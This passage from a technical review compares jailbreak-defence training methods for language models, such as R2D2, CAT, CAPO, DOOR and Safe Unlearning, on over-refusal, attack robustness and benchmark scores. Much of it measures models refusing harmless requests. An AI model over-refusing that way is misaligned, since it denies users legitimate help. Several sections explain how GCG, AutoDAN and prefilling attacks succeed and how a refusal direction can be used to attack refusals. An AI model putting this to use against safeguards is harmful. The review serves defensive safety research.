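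Researchers had tested R2D2's safety with the template but its usefulness without it. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, so training did not appear to have made it less useful. With the template, it refused 308 of the 5,700 questions, or 5.4%, while Zephyr refused none. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that R2D2 cannot be both robust and useful in the same mode, because it is robust only with the template and useful only without it.

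A test of over-refusal needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful training data, as well as the same template that users' messages go through. MT-Bench uses the template, but R2D2 still scored reasonably well on it. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench's prompts, which are not in HarmBench's style.

### Refusal rates across studies

The table gives figures from three studies, all in percent. Rows from different studies are not comparable because the studies used different prompts, models and ways of counting. Lower figures are generally better in the first two groups, and higher figures in the third.

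| Defence | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues: safe XSTest prompts refused** | **Llama 3.1 8B** | **Mistral 7B** |
| None | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Refusal training (SFT) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| DPO, large β | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| DPO, small β | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| RMU | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6 | 7.2 |
| **Zhao and colleagues: XSTest prompts refused** | **Llama 3 8B** | **Gemma 2 2B** |
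| None | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Refusal training after partial answers | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 45.6 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| **Sheshadri and colleagues: harmless requests answered** | **Llama 2 7B Chat** | **Llama 3 8B Instruct** |
| None | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Away and toward losses, no attack | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 93.8 | – |
| Embedding attacks | 94.4 | – |
| Embedding and activation attacks | 96.2 | 99.8 |

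The first group shows that a model can be robust without a high rate of over-refusal. On Llama, Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning resisted GCG about equally well, and Circuit Breaker did better against PAIR. Circuit Breaker refused 13 of the 250 safe prompts, while Safe Unlearning refused 74. On Mistral, Safe Unlearning refused fewer than Circuit Breaker. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate for Llama when training Safe Unlearning, which may account for some of its higher refusal rate there.

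Refusal counts may also make Circuit Breaker look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with it often answer harmful requests with strings of nonsense, whereas models trained with Safe Unlearning usually refuse fluently. If a model also answers borderline questions with nonsense, a count of refusals can miss those failures.

Safe Unlearning's refusals seem to depend more on what a request looks like than on its subject. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the penalised answers. For example, one penalised answer recommends a VPN for downloading pirated files, and the matching question asks about legal uses of a VPN. The trained Mistral model gave useful answers to 99% of these questions. The trained Llama model did so for 97%, even though it refused almost 30% of XSTest's safe prompts.

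The second group almost certainly includes XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, although Zhao and colleagues describe the figures as refusals of benign ones. If only the 250 safe prompts were used, every rate from a single run would be a multiple of 0.4%. Several figures, including the original Llama model's 40.9%, are not, but all of them match a whole number of prompts out of 450. A model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe ones would score 44.4%. The DPO-trained Llama model scored 45.6%, so it refused at least five safe prompts, but the lower figures could come from many mixtures of correct and mistaken refusals.

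The third group consists of harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful training data. The defences lowered Llama 2's compliance with these requests by a few percentage points and barely lowered Llama 3's. The standard errors for the defended Llama 2 models range from 1.6 to 3.5 points over three training runs, so the differences between those defences could be due to chance.

The model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with R2D2 answered 93.8% of these requests, while Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2 model answered 42.5% of Xhonneux and colleagues' commands. One likely reason for the difference is that Sheshadri and colleagues started from a finished chat model, and Mazeika and colleagues from a base model with no chat training. The requests also differed, so the two results don't show how much the starting point matters.

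### Whether the penalty or the refusal term is to blame

Zhang and colleagues' results are the closest to a direct test of whether penalising harmful responses causes over-refusal, because Safe Unlearning differs from SFT mainly in its away loss, which applies that penalty. On Llama, SFT raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts by 0.4 percentage points over the undefended model, and Safe Unlearning raised them by a further 25.2 points. On Mistral, SFT raised them by 2.8 points and Safe Unlearning by a further 1.6. The penalty therefore seems to cause most of the over-refusal in Llama, but not in Mistral.

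Penalising harmful responses may not cause refusals by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal term from Safe Unlearning, both models replied to harmful requests with repetitive nonsense, such as "user" over and over. On borderline requests, the penalty may make a helpful answer less likely while the refusal term determines what replaces it. Zhang and colleagues didn't report XSTest results for the version without a refusal term, so their ablation can't confirm this.

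RMU provides some evidence that training can increase refusals of harmless requests even without a refusal term in the loss. It only disrupts the model's activations on harmful text, yet it raised Llama's refusal rate from 4.0% to 11.6%. On Mistral, refusals fell slightly.

Training can cause over-refusal even without a penalty on harmful responses. Xue and colleagues' models refused most borderline requests after training without such a penalty. DeRTa also has none, but it caused heavy over-refusal on XSTest. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have caused so little over-refusal in Zhang and colleagues' tests because its training data contained few refusals, each written for its specific request, and many more harmless dialogues.

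The other comparisons are less informative:

- **DPO.** A smaller β raised refusals on Llama from 8.8% to 35.6%, but it strengthens the push towards refusals as well as the penalty.
- **DOOR.** Adding the penalty to refusal training led to five more refusals out of 450 prompts on Llama and three more on Gemma, and some of these may have been correct refusals of unsafe prompts.
- **Latent adversarial training.** The baseline that Sheshadri and colleagues call refusal training already contains an away loss, so its 93.6% compliance reflects both terms.
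- **CAT.** Xhonneux and colleagues blame both losses for the over-refusal in their early runs, but they give no figures.

Training on partial answers may also cause models to refuse harmless requests, because some of these answers stop before they contain anything harmful, as with "Here are the steps". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model then learns to switch to a refusal after harmless openings, and that W-DOOR may make this worse by giving extra weight to the words that start a refusal.

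Researchers could separate the effects of the two loss terms by training four models on the same retain data: one with only the away loss, one with only the toward loss, one with both and one with neither. They would need to count nonsense replies to safe prompts separately from refusals, because the away loss alone may produce mostly nonsense.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to include borderline harmless requests in the training data, with helpful answers. Zhang and colleagues say the paper that introduced Circuit Breaker showed that this can substantially reduce over-refusal. In tests of DeRTa, adding some XSTest prompts to the training data cut refusals on the remaining ones by more than two-thirds, but also reduced robustness somewhat. Because the training and test prompts came from the same small collection, the improvement on other borderline requests may be smaller.

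Xue and colleagues' trigger data applies the same idea, but nobody has to write the borderline requests by hand. It has a similar drawback, since their models refused slightly fewer harmful requests than those trained with Alpaca. Developers can generate such data from any set of harmful requests, including those used for an away loss, but nobody has reported how well it offsets the over-refusal that a penalty causes.

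A second approach is to limit how far training pushes the losses, as CAT's cut-offs and CAPO's target gap do. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO led to fewer refusals of harmless commands than CAT. The cut-offs alone don't solve the problem, since CAT still made the model refuse about a third of these commands.

A model's activations can also be corrected while it is running. LATPC, proposed in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), does this after a form of latent adversarial training. During training, it estimates how the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and keeps the dimensions in which the difference is most consistent. It subtracts that difference from the activations on harmful requests, imitating a jailbreak that makes the requests look harmless, and trains the model to refuse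 anyway. The loss has a refusal term and a retain term but no penalty on harmful answers.

Yi and colleagues argue that this training can also make harmless requests with alarming wording look harmful to the model. LATPC therefore adds a simple linear classifier at each layer, trained to distinguish such requests from plainly harmless ones. If H is the layer's activation for a request, the classifier estimates the probability that the request is of the alarming but harmless kind as

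p = σ(W · H + b)

where σ is the logistic function and W and b are learned. If p exceeds a threshold P₀ close to zero, LATPC replaces H with

H′ = H + [(σ⁻¹(P₀) − W · H − b) / ‖W‖] · W / ‖W‖

LATPC makes the smallest change to the activation H that brings the classifier's estimate, p, down to the threshold, P₀. If p is 0.9 and P₀ is 0.01, for example, the classifier's score, W · H + b, has to fall from about 2.2 to about −4.6, so LATPC moves the activation by 6.8 / ‖W‖ towards the harmless side. The rest of the model then processes the request as if it looked ordinary. The correction takes little computation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

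The main risk of LATPC's correction is that it could also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Yi and colleagues say that the correction applies only to harmless requests that the model would wrongly treat as harmful. But the classifier they describe is trained only on two kinds of harmless request. A harmful request with the same alarming wording could score just as highly, and LATPC would then move the model's activations in the same direction as a jailbreak would. Training the classifier on harmful requests as well could reduce this risk, but it would then have to distinguish harmful requests from borderline ones, which is difficult for the model itself.

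## General ability and how the balance shifts during training

Training against jailbreaks usually lowers a model's scores on multiple-choice tests by a few percentage points or less, though its conversation scores can fall further. The retain loss limits these drops. The balance between robustness and usefulness also depends on when training stops. In a 2026 rerun of R2D2, the model refused everything at first. Later in training, it answered most harmless requests but was easy to jailbreak. In tests of DOOR and related methods, longer training often reduced both over-refusal and successful attacks.

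### Ways to preserve ability

The simplest retain loss, used by R2D2, CAT and DOOR, is the ordinary prediction loss on everyday dialogues. But the model learns to imitate the dialogues, including their style and mistakes. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that this may shift its predictions on unrelated tasks.

A second kind of retain loss penalises differences between the trained model's predictions and the original model's on harmless text. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One common form, for a single position in the text, is

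KL = Σᵥ P₀(v) log [P₀(v) / P(v)]

where v runs over all possible next tokens, P₀ is the original model's probability and P is the trained model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree.

To compare the two losses, suppose the next word in a harmless dialogue is "A", but the original model gives "The" a probability of 0.7 and "A" only 0.2. A unit step on the prediction loss raises the logit of "A" by 0.8 and lowers that of "The" by 0.7, so it changes the model even though either word would be fine. A unit step on the KL penalty changes each word's logit by P₀ − P, its original probability minus its current one, which is zero at the start. If the away loss later cuts the probability of "The" to 0.5, the KL penalty raises its logit by 0.2.

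Sheshadri and colleagues found that a KL penalty generally worked better than chat data. Their main results don't show by how much, because they used the penalty on Llama 3 and chat data on Llama 2, and the two models differ in other ways. The KL penalty requires the original model's predictions throughout training, and it only makes sense if the original model is worth preserving. R2D2 needed chat data because it started from a base model that still had to learn to hold a conversation.

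CAPO has no retain loss and relies on its comparison with a frozen reference model to keep the trained model close to the original. This follows the derivation of DPO, which starts from a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. However, that penalty covers only the training prompts, which in CAPO are all harmful, so nothing in the loss directly protects answers to harmless prompts. CAPO's target gap may do more to keep the model close to the original, because once the refusal is far enough ahead of the harmful answer, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

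None of these options guarantees that the harmless data includes requests that look harmful. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), a newer form of latent training, therefore uses three sets of 1,000 prompts each: harmful requests, UltraChat dialogues and borderline harmless requests from OR-Bench. It uses separate borderline requests for training and testing.

### What MMLU and MT-Bench show

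The table compares models before and after training. MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn version of MT-Bench, so their MT-Bench scores are not comparable with the others.

| Model and defence | MMLU before | MMLU after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Xhonneux and colleagues** | | | | |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 69.4 | 67.3 | 8.14 | 7.39 |
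| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 69.4 | 67.2 | 8.14 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.9 | 38.3 | 5.76 | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 38.9 | 37.5 | 5.76 | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 54.3 | 50.7 | 6.74 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 60.3 | 56.7 | 7.28 | 5.51 |
| **Sheshadri and colleagues** | | | | |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, R2D2 | 46.4 | 44.1 | 6.33 | 5.69 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, embedding attacks | 46.4 | 44.8 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, away and toward losses only | 63.8 | 63.9 | 8.39 | 8.36 |
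| Llama 3 8B Instruct, embedding and activation attacks | 63.8 | 61.3 | 8.39 | 8.29 |

CAT lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points and MT-Bench scores by an average of 1.1 points out of 10. The drop on MT-Bench may be larger partly because Xhonneux and colleagues used the chat template for MT-Bench but not for MMLU, so refusals learned in conversation would show up mainly in MT-Bench. If a judge gives a refusal 1 point and an ordinary answer 7, refusing one prompt in six lowers a model's average score by 1 point. A model that answers every prompt slightly worse could get the same score.

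The original R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench and Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5, but the gap can't be attributed to the defence alone because the two models share a base but had different chat training. The gap also depends heavily on which model R2D2 is compared with. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, R2D2 scored 5.74 and Zephyr, which also comes from the Mistral base, scored 7.28. The Llama 2 result is better evidence because it compares the same model before and after R2D2 training, which lowered its score by 0.64 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 over three training runs.

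### Whether the attacks or the losses do the damage

On Llama 3, the away and toward losses alone left both scores almost unchanged, while adding perturbations lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The two losses alone cut GCG's success rate by four-fifths, so much of the gain against that attack came without a measurable drop in ability. Defending against PAIR still required the perturbations.

Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar drop in general ability when they added latent attacks to other kinds of training. When they trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, adding the attacks lowered its MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%. When they used DPO to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully), adding the attacks lowered the score by less than one point.

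CAPO shows the same pattern on Gemma 2B. Training lowered MMLU by 0.1 points without perturbations and by 1.4 points with them. Using a single large perturbation step instead of ten small ones increased the drop to 2.5 points. But CAPO without perturbations barely improved robustness, so its smaller drop in MMLU is not much of an advantage.

Results on ARC, the school science test, are harder to interpret. CAPO without perturbations raised Gemma's score by 9.4 points on the easier questions and 10.7 on the harder ones. Training on refusals can't have taught the model that much science, but it may have changed how the model spreads probability among the listed answers. It is therefore unclear whether Gemma's 10.9-point drop on the easier questions with CAT reflects lost knowledge.

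Methods that train without attacks can also preserve general ability. Zhang and colleagues' Safe Unlearning left general benchmark scores almost unchanged, and the trained models still answered at least 97% of the harmless questions related to the penalised answers. Those questions are a stricter test than MMLU, since a penalty is most likely to damage knowledge related to the text it suppresses.

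### HellaSwag after DPO and DOOR

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on HellaSwag, in percent. As in their jailbreak tests, "refusal training" is DOOR without the penalty.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.7 | 53.6 |
| Refusal training | 56.4 | 51.3 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 47.8 |
| DOOR | 56.5 | 50.4 |
| W-DOOR | 57.3 | 50.7 |

The penalty itself seems to have little effect on general ability. Compared with refusal training, DOOR scored 0.1 points higher on Llama and 0.9 lower on Gemma. DPO lowered Gemma's score the most, by 5.8 points. This may be connected with DPO's tendency to move probability to replies that are neither the refusal nor the rejected answer.

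Zhao and colleagues attribute W-DOOR's high score on Llama to its token weights, which keep the model from learning unimportant words in refusals. But on Gemma, plain refusal training scored slightly higher than W-DOOR.

The same comparison included two released Llama 3 models with other defences. Circuit Breaker kept almost all of the original accuracy, at 57.4%. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method designed to stop later fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards, scored 52.2%. Defending against fine-tuning may therefore reduce ability more than defending against jailbreak prompts, although one model is not enough to establish this.

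### Varying CAPO's attack size and target gap

Two CAPO settings directly affect the balance: the attack size ε, and β, which sets the target gap of 1/(2β) between the refusal and the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma 2B with different values. They measured usefulness with MMLU and robustness with the lowest loss GCG could reach on a harmful target, where a higher loss means a more robust model.

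The seven models ranged from highly robust but useless to slightly more useful but less robust than the original. No setting was best on both measures.

The results for β follow from the formula, in which the target gap is 1 when β = 0.5 and grows without limit as β approaches zero. Reducing β from 0.5 to the bottom of the range raised the GCG loss from 0.8 to 6.1. If that loss is an average per token, the probability of a typical harmful token under attack fell from about 45% to 0.2%. But MMLU also fell, from about 38% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The reference model therefore does little to preserve general ability when the target gap is large.

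At one end of the range of ε, the model had a GCG loss near zero and an MMLU score of about 39%. At the other end, it had a GCG loss of about 14.9 and an MMLU score of zero. Zero is worse than guessing, so the second model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of attack size. According to its main text, larger attacks make the model more robust and less useful, but in the appendix the reverse happens as ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text is more plausible because the 39% score almost matches the original model's 38.9%, as expected if a very weak attack had barely changed the model. Larger attacks also force the model to refuse a wider region of embeddings, which is more likely to include harmless requests. The published CAPO version of Gemma used ε = 0.1 and still scored 37.5% on MMLU, so the score of zero probably came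 from a larger value. The maximum given in the main text is 0.3.

### R2D2 at successive checkpoints

The sweeps compare finished models, but the balance can also shift within a single training run. Lan and colleagues tracked the balance during their 500-step rerun of R2D2 on the base version of Mistral 7B. For comparison, they trained the same base model on chat data alone.

The main robustness test used one fixed set of GCG attacks on every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Three checkpoints of the R2D2 run were also tested with new GCG and AutoDAN attacks generated against each one. Over-refusal was measured on XSTest's safe prompts, counting partial refusals.

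XSTest doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, so Lan and colleagues added 60 harmless prompts on everyday help, reasoning, writing, extracting information and coding, along with some from XSTest. Three annotators rated the answers as clearly helpful, partly helpful or not helpful, without knowing which checkpoint had produced them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | R2D2, step 50 | R2D2, step 250 | R2D2, step 500 | Chat data only, step 500 |
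|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GCG attacks that succeeded | 0.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 57.8 |
| New GCG attacks that succeeded | 0.0 | 41.5 | 61.3 | – |
| New AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | 0.0 | 15.8 | 27.0 | – |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 100.0 | 66.4 | 22.8 | 7.6 |
| Harmless prompts with at least a partly helpful answer | 0.0 | 63.3 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Harmless prompts with a clearly helpful answer | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 21.7 |

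At step 50, R2D2 refused every prompt, including all 60 harmless ones, which is the only reason it appeared perfectly robust, even against new attacks. The away and toward losses must have caused these refusals, not the starting model's lack of chat training, because the model trained on chat data alone gave at least partly helpful answers to 93.3% of the harmless prompts by step 50.

By step 500, R2D2 was about as helpful as the chat-only model on the prompts it answered. It refused eight of the 60 prompts and gave at least a partly helpful answer to the other 52. The low share of clearly helpful answers evidently results from the short chat training, since the chat-only model did no better. But R2D2 also became much easier to jailbreak over the same period.

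The fixed attacks understated that weakness. At step 250 they succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for new GCG attacks. A developer who reused old attacks to choose a checkpoint could pick this one as a good compromise and miss most of its vulnerability. It is also unclear how much protection R2D2 still gave against GCG at step 500, because the chat-only model was not tested with new attacks.

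The loss functions may explain the shift, though Lan and colleagues didn't test this. When the model refuses everything, the away and toward losses quickly become small, particularly in this implementation, which stops penalising a harmful token once it is rare. The retain loss then supplies most of the gradient and teaches the model to answer. As the model answers more, some attacks in the training pool should work again and raise the other two losses. But each attack is updated by only five GCG steps at a time, so the model can learn to resist these attacks and remain vulnerable to a longer search.

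The original R2D2 model resisted new GCG attacks far better than the rerun did at step 500. It also refused more than half of the harmless commands in a later test, so its training may have followed a similar course but stopped when the model was more cautious. The rerun's lower weight on the away and toward losses may also explain some of the difference.

### Directions that affect both refusal and usefulness

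Lan and colleagues also studied what controls refusals inside the model. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and safe requests, at many layers and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. Each difference gives a direction in activation space. They kept only the directions whose removal barely changed predictions on safe prompts, then chose the one that scored highest on a measure of its influence on refusal.

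They then removed that direction from the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answers. In a stronger test, they removed three directions at the same layer. The table gives the results at step 500, in percent.

| Removed from activations | Fixed GCG attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless prompts with at least a partly helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0 | 22.8 | 86.7 |
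| One direction | 0.3 | 36.4 | 71.7 |
| Three directions | 0.0 | 96.8 | 38.3 |

A small change inside the model made it refuse almost every safe XSTest prompt and more than halved its usefulness. The same internal directions affect how it responds to both attacks and ordinary requests. In the chat-only model, removing three directions had much smaller effects. Attack success fell from 57.8% to 48.8%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 7.6% to 10.0%.

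Surprisingly, removing a difference between harmful and safe requests made the model refuse more. The late R2D2 model may use these directions to recognise requests it can answer, and refuse by default without them. The chat-only model never had refusal training, so it has no such default.

Removing one direction nearly eliminates successful attacks from the fixed set with a moderate loss of usefulness, which looks like a reasonable tradeoff. But changes to the model easily disrupt GCG strings, so an attacker who ran a new search against the altered model might do much better.

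Removing directions at step 50 cut the share of safe XSTest prompts refused from 100% to zero, but the model's answers to the separate set of harmless prompts were all empty or nonsensical. Counting only refusals would have missed this failure.

The best direction was in a late layer until step 100 but had moved to the first layer by step 250. The number of independent directions involved stayed close to one, which suggests that R2D2 didn't build several separate refusal mechanisms, so that some would still work if an attack disabled one. The amount of internal change didn't predict robustness either. By step 500, the relevant directions had rotated by up to 53 degrees in the chat-only model, compared with 43 degrees in the more robust R2D2 model.

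Latent adversarial training may concentrate refusal in a similar way. *Latent adversarial training (LAT) improves the representation*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that more of the variation between harmful and harmless requests lay along two directions after latent adversarial training than after ordinary safety training or training against embedding attacks. A refusal direction computed from the latent-trained model was also more effective for attacking refusals. Someone with access to the weights could exploit this, even if the model resists jailbreak prompts well.

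These findings come from one 7-billion-parameter model and a single training run of each kind. With 60 prompts, one answer changes the usefulness score by 1.7 percentage points, so the scores can reveal a collapse but not small differences. GCG and AutoDAN were the only new attacks tested, so the results don't show how well rewording or multi-turn attacks would have worked.

### Longer training with DOOR

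Zhao and colleagues tracked Gemma 2 2B over ten epochs (passes through the training data) to compare refusal training, DPO, DOOR and W-DOOR. They measured robustness by resistance to prefilling.

Most of the robustness appeared in the first epoch, and later epochs added little. HellaSwag accuracy usually fell in the first epoch, then recovered and sometimes exceeded the original model's. It must have fallen again later, because every method finished below the original score. Most methods reached their best balance between HellaSwag accuracy and resistance to prefilling within three epochs. After that, DPO lost the most accuracy, and W-DOOR stayed close to its best balance the longest.

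Over-refusal, by contrast, didn't increase with longer training, and the best combination of low over-refusal and resistance to prefilling usually came at the end. With W-DOOR, both the refusal rate and the success rate of prefilling attacks fell over the ten epochs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones need not conflict, because further training can help the model distinguish them.

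A developer who tracks HellaSwag scores would therefore stop training earlier than one who tracks over-refusal.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies show that over-refusal can fall as training continues. Robustness collapsed in the R2D2 rerun but improved slightly in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

The disagreement may come partly from the use of different attacks. DOOR trains the model to refuse after the start of a harmful answer, so a prefilling test closely matches its training. Lan and colleagues ran new GCG searches against the late checkpoints, and nobody has reported such searches for each epoch of DOOR. But the fixed GCG attacks also became more successful during the R2D2 rerun, so new attacks can't explain the whole difference.

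Another possible cause is how over-refusal was measured. Zhao and colleagues' XSTest rates probably include the unsafe prompts, so a falling rate could mean fewer correct refusals as well as fewer mistaken ones. For W-DOOR, at least some of the fall may be a real improvement. Its final rate was 44.0%, and any earlier rate above 44.4%, the share of XSTest prompts that are unsafe, must have included refusals of safe prompts.

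The timing of the measurements may also matter. The first epoch of DOOR had about 400 updates (800 training examples in batches of two), so the model could have gone through a phase of refusing everything and left it before the first measurement. However, DOOR used smaller batches than the R2D2 rerun, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

Differences in training probably matter most. Zhao and colleagues started DOOR from a finished chat model that could already answer harmless requests and refuse many harmful ones. They used varied refusals and gave the retain loss four times the weight of the safety loss. The R2D2 rerun started from a base model, used one fixed refusal, and gave the away and toward losses the same combined weight as the retain loss. Its model could easily begin by refusing everything, and then had to learn which requests to answer while the attacks in its training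 pool kept changing. DOOR's model could already roughly separate harmful from harmless requests, and ten passes over the same examples could refine that distinction.
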